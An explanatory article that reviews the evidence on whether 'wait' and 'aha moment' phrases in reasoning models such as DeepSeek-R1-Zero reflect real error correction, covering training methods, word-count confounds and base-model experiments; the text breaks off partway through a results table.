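# Do "wait" and "aha moment" phrases in reasoning models reflect real error correction?

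## What is the "aha moment", and where did the idea come from?

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. The working can run to thousands of words, with phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check" throughout. An "aha moment" is a passage where the model stops to re-examine what it has written. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, popularized the term in January 2025 with a passage from an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reinforcement learning that produced this model included no instruction to re-examine its work, and DeepSeek took the passage as a sign that the model had learned to do so on its own. Researchers still disagree about whether this habit is real error correction or mostly a way of writing.

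The idea that training could produce self-correction was a few months older. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced the o1 model and credited reinforcement learning with teaching it to "recognize and correct its mistakes". But OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and showed users a model-written summary, so outsiders could not check the claim. DeepSeek released its models for public download and published excerpts of their output.

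DeepSeek published two versions of its account. The January preprint is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the peer-reviewed article, which appeared in *Nature* that September, is Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Most of the numbers are in the article's long supplement.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which can continue text but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions or please users. R1-Zero's base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the supplement, DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, including web pages and e-books that contained a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web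 pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model had already been trained on plenty of worked reasoning, both human and machine-written.

The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example answers to imitate. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero and went straight to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score was mainly an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For a mathematics problem, the program gave 1 if the model's answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A second reward, with the same weight, went to responses that put their working, known as the reasoning trace or chain of thought, between a pair of tags. Neither reward measured the quality of the trace.

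The prompt was also simple, telling the model to think first and then answer. DeepSeek's researchers left out any request for reflection because they wanted to see what would develop without one. Many later experiments copy this recipe of applying outcome rewards directly to a base model, and "R1-Zero-like training" is a convenient name for it.

DeepSeek updated the model based on rewards using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from its earlier work on mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO, an older and widely used method, trains a second network, often similar in size to the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO works without a second network. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

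Suppose the model answers a problem sixteen times and gets it right four times. Leaving the formatting reward aside, the average reward is 0.25. The four right responses score above the average and become more likely, while the twelve wrong ones become less likely. If all sixteen are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, makes this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The method needs a base model that can already get the right answer occasionally.

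With an outcome reward, GRPO also gives every token in a response the same credit. If a trace contains a "wait" and ends in the right answer, training reinforces the "wait" along with the algebra, whether or not it helped. Kambhampati objects to reading too much into the traces because dead ends and tangents receive the same reward as the steps that mattered.

Guo and colleagues report training the model for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses apiece. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for high-school students, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The preprint had reported a final accuracy of 71.0%. Responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the model was not rewarded for length.

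### The passage

The famous excerpt comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The trace squares both sides, isolates the remaining root, squares again and arrives at

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0.

Then the model stops and writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment", says it will re-evaluate step by step, returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as the model learning to spend more time thinking about a problem by reconsidering its first approach. The preprint also calls it an aha moment for the researchers, and says it shows the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning.

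The quartic is correct. It factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a), and only one of its four roots, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, satisfies the original equation. Squaring introduced the other three. The problem does contain a trap, because the four roots add up to zero and a solver who forgot to discard the false ones would answer zero, an error that a good second look would catch.

The printed excerpt is the original example of self-correction in these models, but it shows neither an error nor a correction. It repeats the first squaring, reaches the same intermediate line as before, and ends before giving an answer. DeepSeek cut text from the excerpt in several places, and the *Nature* version marks one cut immediately before the interruption, so the missing text may have contained an error that the model later corrected.

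On January 25, 2025, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that self-reflection could emerge in a model with 7 billion parameters after reinforcement learning on only 8,000 mathematics problems. They had run many of their experiments before DeepSeek's release. A University of California, Berkeley team led by the PhD student Jiayi Pan built *TinyZero*, which applied DeepSeek's recipe to a base model with 3 billion parameters. One of its tasks was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The project page invited readers to experience the "Ahah moment" for less than $30, and The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported the price. The low cost was good publicity for the method. It might also mean that the behavior needed little training because the base models already had it.

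### The word counts

In the *Nature* version, Guo and colleagues characterize the aha moment in a more measurable way, by a sudden increase in the word "wait" during training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek toned down its human-like descriptions of the model in response to reviewers' comments, though the phrase "power and beauty" stayed in. The term "aha moment" has since been used both for a single passage where a model stops and re-evaluates and for the point in training when such passages become common.

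The evidence for the second meaning is a set of word counts in the supplement. Three experts each thought up words that suggest reflection and merged their lists into ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Reflection markers are words and phrases like these that signal re-checking or a change of course. Over the training run, the total count of the ten words rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. But "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

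Over the same run, DeepSeek tracked accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. Accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.90 on the hardest level and from about 0.78 to 0.95 on the next hardest. A reader could naturally conclude from the two trends that the model got better at hard problems because it had learned to check itself.

The counts can't support that conclusion because they are raw totals, not rates per thousand words, and the responses were getting much longer at the same time. If the average response also grew five- to sevenfold, the ten words were no more frequent per thousand words at the end than at the beginning. Several of them are also common in ordinary mathematical writing. "Evaluate" can refer to an integral, "error" can refer to a quantity being bounded, and "but" can appear in "x is an integer but not a prime", all without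 any reconsideration of earlier steps.

"Wait" is a better marker, since it has few other uses in a mathematical solution. However, its use spiked around the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, at step 8,200. Guo and colleagues say this change caused both performance and response length to jump. Some of what looks like a sudden discovery by the model may therefore reflect the longer limit. The change can't explain everything, because "wait" had begun to appear thousands of steps earlier.

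On the three easiest levels of MATH problems, the model's accuracy quickly reached 0.90 to 0.95 and stayed there. Those gains came early in the run, when "wait" was still rare, so they did not depend on the model using the word often. The late gains on hard problems may be different, but a simultaneous rise in accuracy and the use of "wait" during a single training run can't show that one caused the other, since nearly everything DeepSeek measured rose during training.

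### R1 is not R1-Zero

Much of what people have seen of this style comes from DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero. DeepSeek built it because R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by September 2025. Its training began with a few thousand example traces, called "cold-start" data, rather than with reinforcement learning alone, and people helped shape how those traces sound.

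According to the supplement, DeepSeek sampled several traces from R1-Zero for each of thousands of prompts and kept the readable ones that ended in a correct answer. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then used these as examples to rewrite many more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that begin by making sense of the problem and then reason with reflection and verification. It chose this style for its product because users find it more engaging. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek attributes the vividness of R1's traces mainly to its own engineering.

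After the cold start, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model and sampled about 600,000 correct reasoning traces from the result. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, fine-tuned again, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. One of the mathematics traces in this larger set opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and soon continues with "Hmm, okay". DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models, based on the Qwen and Llama families, on data R1 had generated, so these "distilled" models learned from R1's way of writing as well as its solutions.

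The intermediate scores show roughly how much the style helps without the rest of the training. An early version of R1, tested just after training on the cold-start data, scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the cold-start set, and the comparison is uneven, with a few thousand examples against 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Still, a model can adopt the style of careful reasoning and be worse at solving problems than a model that shows less of it.

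The use of "wait" in R1's output therefore has two sources. Part of it comes from R1-Zero, where only the rewards shaped the writing, and part from text that annotators and a rewriting model shaped toward a particular voice. R1-Zero is the cleaner case for studying what reinforcement learning does by itself, but even there the evidence consists of one trimmed excerpt and a word count. The count treats every "wait" the same, whether the model goes on to find a mistake or just repeats the same correct algebra. It therefore doesn't show how often the model finds a mistake after "wait", or whether it would have reached the same answer without writing the word.

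## What would count as real reflection, and how can it be measured?

The claim that a model reflects on its own work can mean at least four different things, and each needs different evidence.

- The marker test: the reasoning trace contains a phrase that announces re-checking.
- The answer test: after the phrase, the model's answer changes from wrong to right.
- The removal test: the result comes out differently if a researcher deletes or alters the check.
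- The internal test: something relevant changes inside the model at that point, such as the answer it is about to give or its confidence in that answer.

As printed, R1-Zero's "Wait, wait" passage is known to pass only the marker test.

### Passing one test and failing another

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, give an example that passes only the marker test. The model has to find the side length, to the nearest hundredth, of the equal-sided octagon left when the corners are cut off a 10-inch square. It gets 10√2 − 10, or about 4.142 inches, and rounds this to 4.14. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute 10√2 − 10 more accurately", repeats the subtraction with more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. The answer was already right, so the check couldn't improve it. The check had almost no effect on how likely the model was to give that answer.

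To measure this effect, Zhao and colleagues cut the trace off after a given sentence, add the words "The final result is", and read off the probability that the model assigns to its original final answer. They then alter the sentence by adding or subtracting up to 3 from the numbers in it, and read the probability again. If the sentence has no numbers, they delete it. They do all this twice, once with the earlier working intact and once with its numbers altered too. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

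TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

Here y* is the answer the full trace led to, s is the sentence, C is the reasoning before it, and s′ and C′ are altered versions of s and C. The score runs from 0 to 1. Every sentence in the octagon check scored below 0.005.

The second half of the formula is needed because a check that confirms a right answer will nearly always look useless when the earlier working is intact. Altering the earlier numbers introduces errors that the check could correct, which gives a rough test of whether it works. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model follows the correct check and recovers the right answer despite the planted errors. In another, the check is also correct, but the model still gives a wrong answer. A reader could not tell from the two checks alone which one worked.

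The score covers one sentence at a time and uses the answer given immediately afterwards, so it can miss a check that only affects the answer several sentences later. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, avoid this problem with a different version of the removal test. They replace a step with an incompatible one and have the model rewrite the rest of the trace several times. But a step can then look unnecessary because the model recovers well without it, and they tried the method on only ten questions.

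A passage can also pass the answer test without any marker. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, a 2025 study that gives models reasoning with planted mistakes, counts "implicit reflection" when a model reaches the right answer without any words that identify the mistake. This definition allows for corrections that the model doesn't state, but it would also count a model that disregarded the planted reasoning and solved the problem from scratch.

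Even a change from a wrong answer to a right one may not mean the model corrected an error in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues found five cases where DeepSeek-R1's re-checking turned a failed answer into a passing one, and in all five the model had only fixed the formatting.

The internal test means something only if researchers choose a particular quantity to measure in advance, because every new word changes a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They often read this quantity with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. Zhao and colleagues changed the activations themselves. In cases where the model's check was correct but its answer was still wrong, they added a fixed vector to the activations for the words of the check. They had computed the vector from the average difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. At the most effective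 layer, this corrected about 51% of the answers. The words of the trace stayed the same, so whether a check affects the answer depends partly on something that isn't visible in the text.

The text still has some value as evidence. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds that three reasoning models' comments on their own steps were an informative but imperfect guide to whether those steps were correct. Steps with a favorable comment were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for an uncertain comment and 45.6% for a negative one. But an accurate comment can fail the removal test if the model would have reached the same answer without it.

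### Four behaviors, and two meanings of "superficial"

In February 2025, a team led by Sea AI Lab in Singapore published a pilot study of base models. For part of it, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, read through responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical base model that many R1-Zero replications used. They saw four behaviors:

1. The model double-checks a right answer and confirms it.
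2. It corrects a wrong one.
3. It spoils a right one. In their example, the model already had the correct x = 12, and the re-check introduced x = 4.
4. It keeps re-checking in a loop and never produces a valid answer.

They called spoiling and looping "superficial self-reflection". Spoiling fails the answer test because the re-check replaces a right answer with a wrong one. It still passes the removal test, because removing the re-check would have left the right answer in place. A re-check can therefore change the result without being useful.

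"Superficial" in this original sense did not include confirming a right answer, but the word now covers any announced re-checking that does not improve the answer. Chen and colleagues, for instance, call the double-checks that models write after reaching an answer largely superficial because they rarely lead to substantive revisions. So a claim that most reflection is superficial could mean that it does harm or only that it has no effect. *First Try Matters* (2025) uses more neutral terms, calling reflection confirmatory when it leaves an answer unchanged and corrective when it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

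Confirmatory reflection also includes a case missing from the Sea AI Lab list, where the model checks a wrong answer and confirms it. This may be the worst outcome for anyone relying on the answer, because the check gives them false reassurance.

### Finding reflection in the text

The simplest way to apply the marker test is to search for words on a list, but the result depends heavily on the words chosen. DeepSeek's list of ten includes "but", "however" and "wait". The Sea AI Lab pilot left out "wait" because a base model may produce it while hallucinating, when the text drifts into made-up or irrelevant material. The fuller paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, March 2025), also left out "try again", which was on the pilot's list, because both phrases had produced too many false positives. Its remaining fifteen entries, which include "recheck", "reconsider",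 "double-check" and "go over the steps", have no overlap with DeepSeek's list.

*From Emergence to Control* (2025) makes the opposite choice and treats "wait" as a reliable indicator because it accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections its keyword list detected in DeepSeek-R1 outputs. That figure measures only how common the word is. Still, a list without "wait" would miss most of the re-checking in R1-style models' outputs, while a list with it would pick up a lot of noise from base models. Each choice makes some sense for the models it was made for, but a difference between counts from the two lists can't simply be attributed to training.

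Vocabulary also varies between model families. Liu and colleagues found that "re-evaluate", "re-examine" and "verify again" were among the most frequent phrases in Qwen2.5 models and never appeared in the DeepSeek models they tested, while Llama models often wrote "think again". A short list of search phrases can make one family look more reflective just because it includes the phrases that family uses most.

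Even a strict list of phrases produces false positives. One question in the paper's appendix asks for the smallest positive multiple of 23 that is 4 more than a multiple of 89. The response proposes to try values of k in turn and, if one fails, to "increase k and check again". That phrase is on the list, but here it describes a step in a search, and the response never goes back over earlier work.

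To catch such errors, and to find reflection that uses none of the listed phrases, Liu and colleagues had a second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read the responses. Its instructions defined self-reflection broadly, including questioning an assumption or considering another approach. But GPT-4o-mini mislabeled an ordinary search as self-reflection. In that response, a model asked for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4 tried 496, found that 3 does not divide it, and moved down to 492, which works.

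They cross-checked the two methods, counting reflection only when both detected it. GPT-4o-mini can reject the "check again" case, and the keyword list can reject the multiples of 4. But this again excludes reflection without a listed phrase, which the second model was partly brought in to find. The combined count is therefore best read as a cautious estimate of explicit reflection.

Results also depend on what a study counts. DeepSeek counted every occurrence of a word, so a response stuck in a loop could add dozens to the total. *ReflCtrl* (2025) splits traces at blank lines and labels each chunk. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) counts a whole response as reflective if it contains a single expression such as "wait" or "verify". For their cross-checked results, Liu and colleagues count the questions for which at least one of eight responses contains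 reflection. If each response independently had a 5% chance of containing reflection, about a third of the questions would be counted.

Newer detectors use more specific criteria. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a language model to decide whether a step is reflection and, if so, whether it merely affirms the previous step. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) look for reasoning shifts, where a model drops one strategy for another. Their detector requires both a cue word and GPT-4o's judgment that a shift occurred. On mathematics problems, it agreed with the majority view of human labelers with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They acknowledge that the detector misses changes of strategy that the model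 doesn't put into words, and that some of what it catches may be mere hedging.

Chen and colleagues divide reflection into four kinds: monitoring the work for errors, considering what would have happened otherwise, identifying the cause of a failure, and changing strategy as a result. They label these and thirteen other kinds of step automatically. Their labels agree with experts at a kappa of 0.811 when all labels are pooled, but the average across categories is only 0.594 because agreement is poor on rare categories. One of these rare categories is identifying the cause of a failure, which is about as close as any category comes to what people usually mean by real reflection.

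### Confounding by difficulty

Even if reflection could be detected perfectly, the difference in accuracy between answers with and without it can be a very misleading measure of its effect. Suppose a model gives 800 answers to easy questions and 200 to hard ones, and it reflects far more often on the hard ones. The difference in accuracy would then partly come from the difficulty of the questions.

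| | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 76 of 80 right (95%) | 648 of 720 right (90%) |
| Hard questions | 42 of 120 right (35%) | 20 of 80 right (25%) |
| All questions | 118 of 200 right (59%) | 668 of 800 right (83.5%) |

Reflective answers are more accurate than the others on both easy and hard questions, yet much less accurate overall. This is because 60% of the reflective answers are to hard questions, compared with only 10% of the others, so the overall gap largely reflects question difficulty. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If both groups had the same mix of 80% easy and 20% hard questions, reflective answers would be right 83% of the time and the others 77%.

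Real data show a milder version of the same distortion. In one set of mathematics results from a small Qwen model, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that traces with a reasoning shift were 11.8 percentage points less accurate than traces without one. When they adjusted for which problem the model was answering, the gap shrank to about 6.2 points, so differences between problems accounted for roughly half of the apparent harm.

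Response length can distort this comparison, just as it can inflate DeepSeek's word counts. In Liu and colleagues' sample of MATH questions, R1-Zero's wrong responses averaged 8,206 characters and its right ones averaged 4,965. If "recheck" appeared at the same rate per character in both, the average wrong response would contain it about 65% more often.

Researchers can control for question difficulty by sampling many responses to the same question and comparing those that contain reflection with those that don't, as Liu and colleagues did with 100 responses per question. However, when an attempt has already gone wrong, the model is more likely to write "let me recheck", and the attempt is also more likely to fail whatever the model writes next. Comparing finished responses therefore can't separate the effect of the check from the effect of what had already gone wrong. The removal test can,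 because it starts from the same partly written trace and changes only the check.

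## Do models write these phrases before reinforcement learning?

Many models write these phrases before reinforcement learning. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's release, the Sea AI Lab pilot study found reflection markers in the output of base models from every family it covered except Llama. Liu, Chen and colleagues described this as the aha moment appearing "at epoch 0", meaning before the model's first pass through the reinforcement learning data. If the phrases were already there, DeepSeek's training did not create them, although it may have made them more common or more useful.

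### The epoch-0 finding

Liu and colleagues took 500 questions from the MATH training set, spread evenly over its subjects and five difficulty levels. Each base model answered every question eight times at each of ten temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.0, giving 40,000 responses per model. At a low temperature, a model nearly always chooses the most likely next token, and raising the temperature makes it choose less likely tokens more often.

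A base model may respond to a bare question by adding more questions, so the researchers wrapped each question in a prompt template. They tried R1-Zero's template and one from Zeng, Huang and colleagues' January experiments, and kept whichever made the model follow instructions better. They then listed the phrases that a human reader accepted as signs of reflection.

| Base models | Phrases observed |
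|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math | "rethink", "recheck", "try again", "let's correct it and verify the steps again" |
| Rho-Math-7B (Microsoft) | "recheck", "re-evaluate", "check again", "try again" |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | "let's try again", "let's think again" |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | none |

The Qwen2.5 models produced the most of these phrases, which tended to be more frequent at higher temperatures. Liu and colleagues also tested the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model on the example question from the January report by Zeng, Huang and colleagues, which had presented self-reflection as a product of reinforcement learning. The base model already corrected itself on that question.

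With 80 attempts at each question, this method will find even phrases that a model rarely writes. It shows that base models write these phrases, but it is weaker evidence of how common they are. The pilot also left out "wait", so it doesn't directly contradict DeepSeek's word counts.

The pilot's result of "none" for Llama needs correcting, given how often Liu and colleagues found "think again" in Llama's responses in March. They don't explain the difference. The pilot had already accepted "let's think again" as a marker for DeepSeek-Math, so a failure to look for the phrase can't explain it. The March template was slightly different, in that it ended by opening the reasoning section for the model. It is probably safest to read "none" as "very few".

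In another part of the pilot, Liu and colleagues counted markers in right and wrong responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smallest model they list. Most markers appeared in wrong responses at every temperature range they plotted, and they concluded that base models are prone to superficial self-reflection. But most of this model's responses were probably wrong. In the March paper, the same template lowered its score on a standard set of 500 MATH test questions from 61.8% to 33.0%. At that accuracy, about two thirds of the markers would have appeared in wrong responses even if right and wrong responses had contained the same number on average. Longer wrong responses and repetitive loops would have raised that share. The count therefore can't show that the re-checks did harm.

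In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems and tracked how often it wrote "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". The base model already wrote "recheck". Training raised its accuracy on the 500 test questions from 52.0% to 77.4%, but "recheck" became no more frequent, and "retry" and "alternatively" did not increase noticeably either. They suspect that a 7-billion-parameter model is too small to develop the behavior quickly, or that the model's developers had already trained it on too many short MATH-style solutions.

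### The model behind R1-Zero

None of these experiments used DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained into R1-Zero. It has 685 billion parameters by Sea AI Lab's count, and behaviors could have emerged in it that never emerged in a model a hundredth of the size. In March, Liu and colleagues tested V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template.

They first checked whether V3-Base behaved like a base model. Given a bare question, Qwen2.5 models answered it every time, much as a chatbot would. Of the six models they tested, V3-Base was the least likely to answer, and they call it a "nearly pure base model". Its output is therefore better evidence about ordinary pretraining than Qwen2.5's.

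V3-Base still produced what they call "a decent amount" of self-reflection. They print three examples, and the differences between them matter.

In one example, the model has to simplify a sum that begins 1/(sin 45° sin 46°) + 1/(sin 47° sin 48°). Early on, it misdescribes the pattern, as if the two angles in each product were two degrees apart. Later it writes "Aha!" when it thinks of applying a triple-angle identity for sine. The exclamation marks a new idea rather than a check of earlier work, and the printed text never corrects the early mistake.

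Another response concerns an element picked at random from the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle. The model begins a calculation, writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking", and tries again. It then gives a correct formula for the number of elements in the first n rows, (n + 1)!/(2!(n − 1)!), which equals 120 for 15 rows. But the model had not written any formula before it broke off, so there was no written error to correct.

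The remaining example is a word problem about two dog walkers. The model finds that its equation has no valid solution, proposes checking for an error, and goes back to the conditions of the problem. The lack of a valid solution is a good reason to suspect an earlier mistake, so this looks more like useful reflection than the other two examples. The excerpt stops before the outcome.

All three examples pass the marker test, but as printed, none is known to pass the answer test. The same is true of R1-Zero's "Wait, wait" passage. R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base on these questions, but its correct responses were also about eight times as long as V3-Base's, which averaged 621 characters, so they had more chances to include a marker.

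### Can a base model correct an error?

The main reply to this evidence is that a model can write "wait" without being able to find a mistake, because base models train on huge numbers of pages where people use the word. Liu and colleagues at Sea AI Lab partly agree. In their pilot, they describe reinforcement learning as turning superficial self-reflection into effective self-reflection. On that view, DeepSeek could be wrong about where the phrases came from but right that reinforcement learning produced the ability to find mistakes.

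To test for the ability, a researcher needs to know that there is an error to find. Essential AI, a San Francisco company, arranged this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* by planting the errors:

1. The researchers start with a question and a correct worked solution, which comes from an existing dataset or from a strong model.
2. They have a strong model introduce small errors, such as a slip in arithmetic or a faulty inference, so that the solution ends in a wrong answer. They also check that the wording doesn't give the errors away.
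3. They add the word "Wait," and let the model under test continue.
4. They mark its final answer, and DeepSeek-V3 judges whether the continuation explicitly recognizes a mistake.

The researchers used that procedure for most of their six tasks, which cover mathematics, code, logic and trivia. They tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly published family of models with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, so the researchers could compare what the models did at different stages of pretraining.

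Six tasks and 40 checkpoints give 240 pairs, and in 231 of them the model recovered from a planted error at least once. That is an easy standard to meet, since one of the tasks contains 9,070 problems. It is more informative that accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the tasks. (Compute is estimated as 6nt, where n is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens.) Some recoveries came very early in training. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on only 38 billion tokens, about 1% of the 4 trillion in a full run, continued one solution with "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number" and began solving the problem step by step.

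Explicit reflection, where the model writes that something is wrong, accounted for most of the improvement on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the share of problems that a model solved with explicit reflection had a correlation of 0.86 with log compute. For implicit reflection, where the model does not mention a mistake, the correlation was 0.01. The judge missed between 24% and 39% of the explicit reflections that people labelled, so some of what it counted as implicit was explicit.

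### What the added "Wait," does

The word "Wait," was the researchers' own addition, so they also measured what it contributed. On GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, they compared three ways of ending the faulty solution. In condition A they added nothing. In condition B they added "Wait, I made a mistake". The ordinary "Wait," came in between, and its accuracy followed this formula:

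acc_Wait = e_Wait × acc_B + (1 − e_Wait) × i_acc_A

- acc_Wait is the share of problems that the model gets right after "Wait,".
- e_Wait is the share of responses after "Wait," in which the model explicitly recognizes a mistake.
- acc_B is the share it gets right in condition B.
- i_acc_A is the share it gets right in condition A without mentioning a mistake.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model gets 60% right in condition B and 10% right without comment in condition A. If it recognizes a mistake in 30% of its responses after "Wait,", the formula predicts 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10%, or 25%. If it recognizes a mistake in 70% of them, the formula predicts 45%. The model does about as well as if someone had told it there was a mistake when it goes on to say so itself, and otherwise about as well as if nobody had added "Wait,". The word therefore helps by making the model more likely to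 admit a mistake explicitly, and longer pretraining strengthens that effect.

Essential AI's researchers conclude that explicit reflection causes the improvement. The comparison supports them, because they changed only the ending of the solution. However, every worked solution in the test was wrong. A model that responded to "Wait," by declaring a mistake every time would have an e_Wait of 1 and would score as well as it does in condition B, even if it couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Outside the test, the same habit could lead it to change right answers to wrong ones. To rule this out, the researchers would need to include correct solutions and count how often the model declares a mistake in them.

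They also ran a version using the models' own errors. For each model size, they kept only the questions that every checkpoint had answered wrongly, then gave each model its own failed attempt with "Wait," added at the end. The models recovered less often, with at least one success in 154 of the 240 pairs. The table gives the correlations with log compute for both versions.

| Task | Planted errors: right answers | Planted errors: explicit reflection | Own errors: right answers | Own errors: explicit reflection |
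|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CruxEval, predicting inputs (code) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CruxEval, predicting outputs (code) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

With planted errors, admissions of error and right answers mostly rose together over pretraining. With the model's own errors, admissions rose fairly steadily on most tasks, but right answers often didn't keep up. On GSM8K, the correlation with pretraining is 0.75 for admissions and 0.26 for right answers. A correlation measures how steady a rise is, not how large, and these questions were hard by design because every checkpoint had already failed them. Even so, the models seem to have learned to write that they were wrong before they learned to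 correct their errors.

So base models have some usable ability to correct errors, and experiments on their internal activations also support this. The ability is clearest when someone else made the error and a researcher prompts the model to look for it. A reasoning model has the harder task of determining when to recheck its own work without being prompted.

### Why the starting model matters

If base models differ in how much they check their work, reinforcement learning should affect them differently. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) tested this with Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, the number game from the *TinyZero* replication. In Countdown, a model might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement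 learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for four behaviors in the models' responses: verifying results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four substantially more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has over twenty times as many parameters.

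The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the behaviors made the difference. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed the behaviors, briefly fine-tuned Llama on these solutions, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This "primed" Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

They then primed Llama using only solutions that reached wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, it did as well as when the solutions were right. Two control versions, one with empty reasoning and one with placeholder text as long as the real solutions, left Llama at about 30–35%, so extra length alone was not enough. The habit of trying something, comparing it with the target and trying again was what helped.

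Training on wrong examples can work because reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers. A model that tries many combinations will sometimes reach the target, and the reward reinforces the whole trace, including the checks. A model that stops after one attempt produces far fewer successful traces to reinforce. A habit of checking can therefore help training even if it seldom works at first, which weakens the objection that writing a phrase is not the same as having a skill.

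Countdown answers are unusually easy to check, though, because the player knows the target in advance and can test any attempt with a line of arithmetic. In most mathematics problems, the model has no target to compare with, and a check may repeat the mistake it was supposed to catch. Gandhi and colleagues expect the principle to carry over to other tasks but say the useful behaviors will probably differ.

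They also noticed a change late in Qwen's training. Earlier, the model would comment on its attempts, as in "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it dropped most of this commentary but kept searching, writing one combination after another until it found one that worked.

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to ten base models. After their January report, they had concluded that Qwen2.5 base models already show reflection before reinforcement learning and may not be representative. They trained every model on about 8,000 mathematics problems with an outcome reward, and used GPT-4o to label behaviors in the responses to a set of olympiad problems. They used Gandhi and colleagues' categories, but replaced working backwards with enumeration (working through all the cases).

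| Base model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B | Behaviors already common | Little change |
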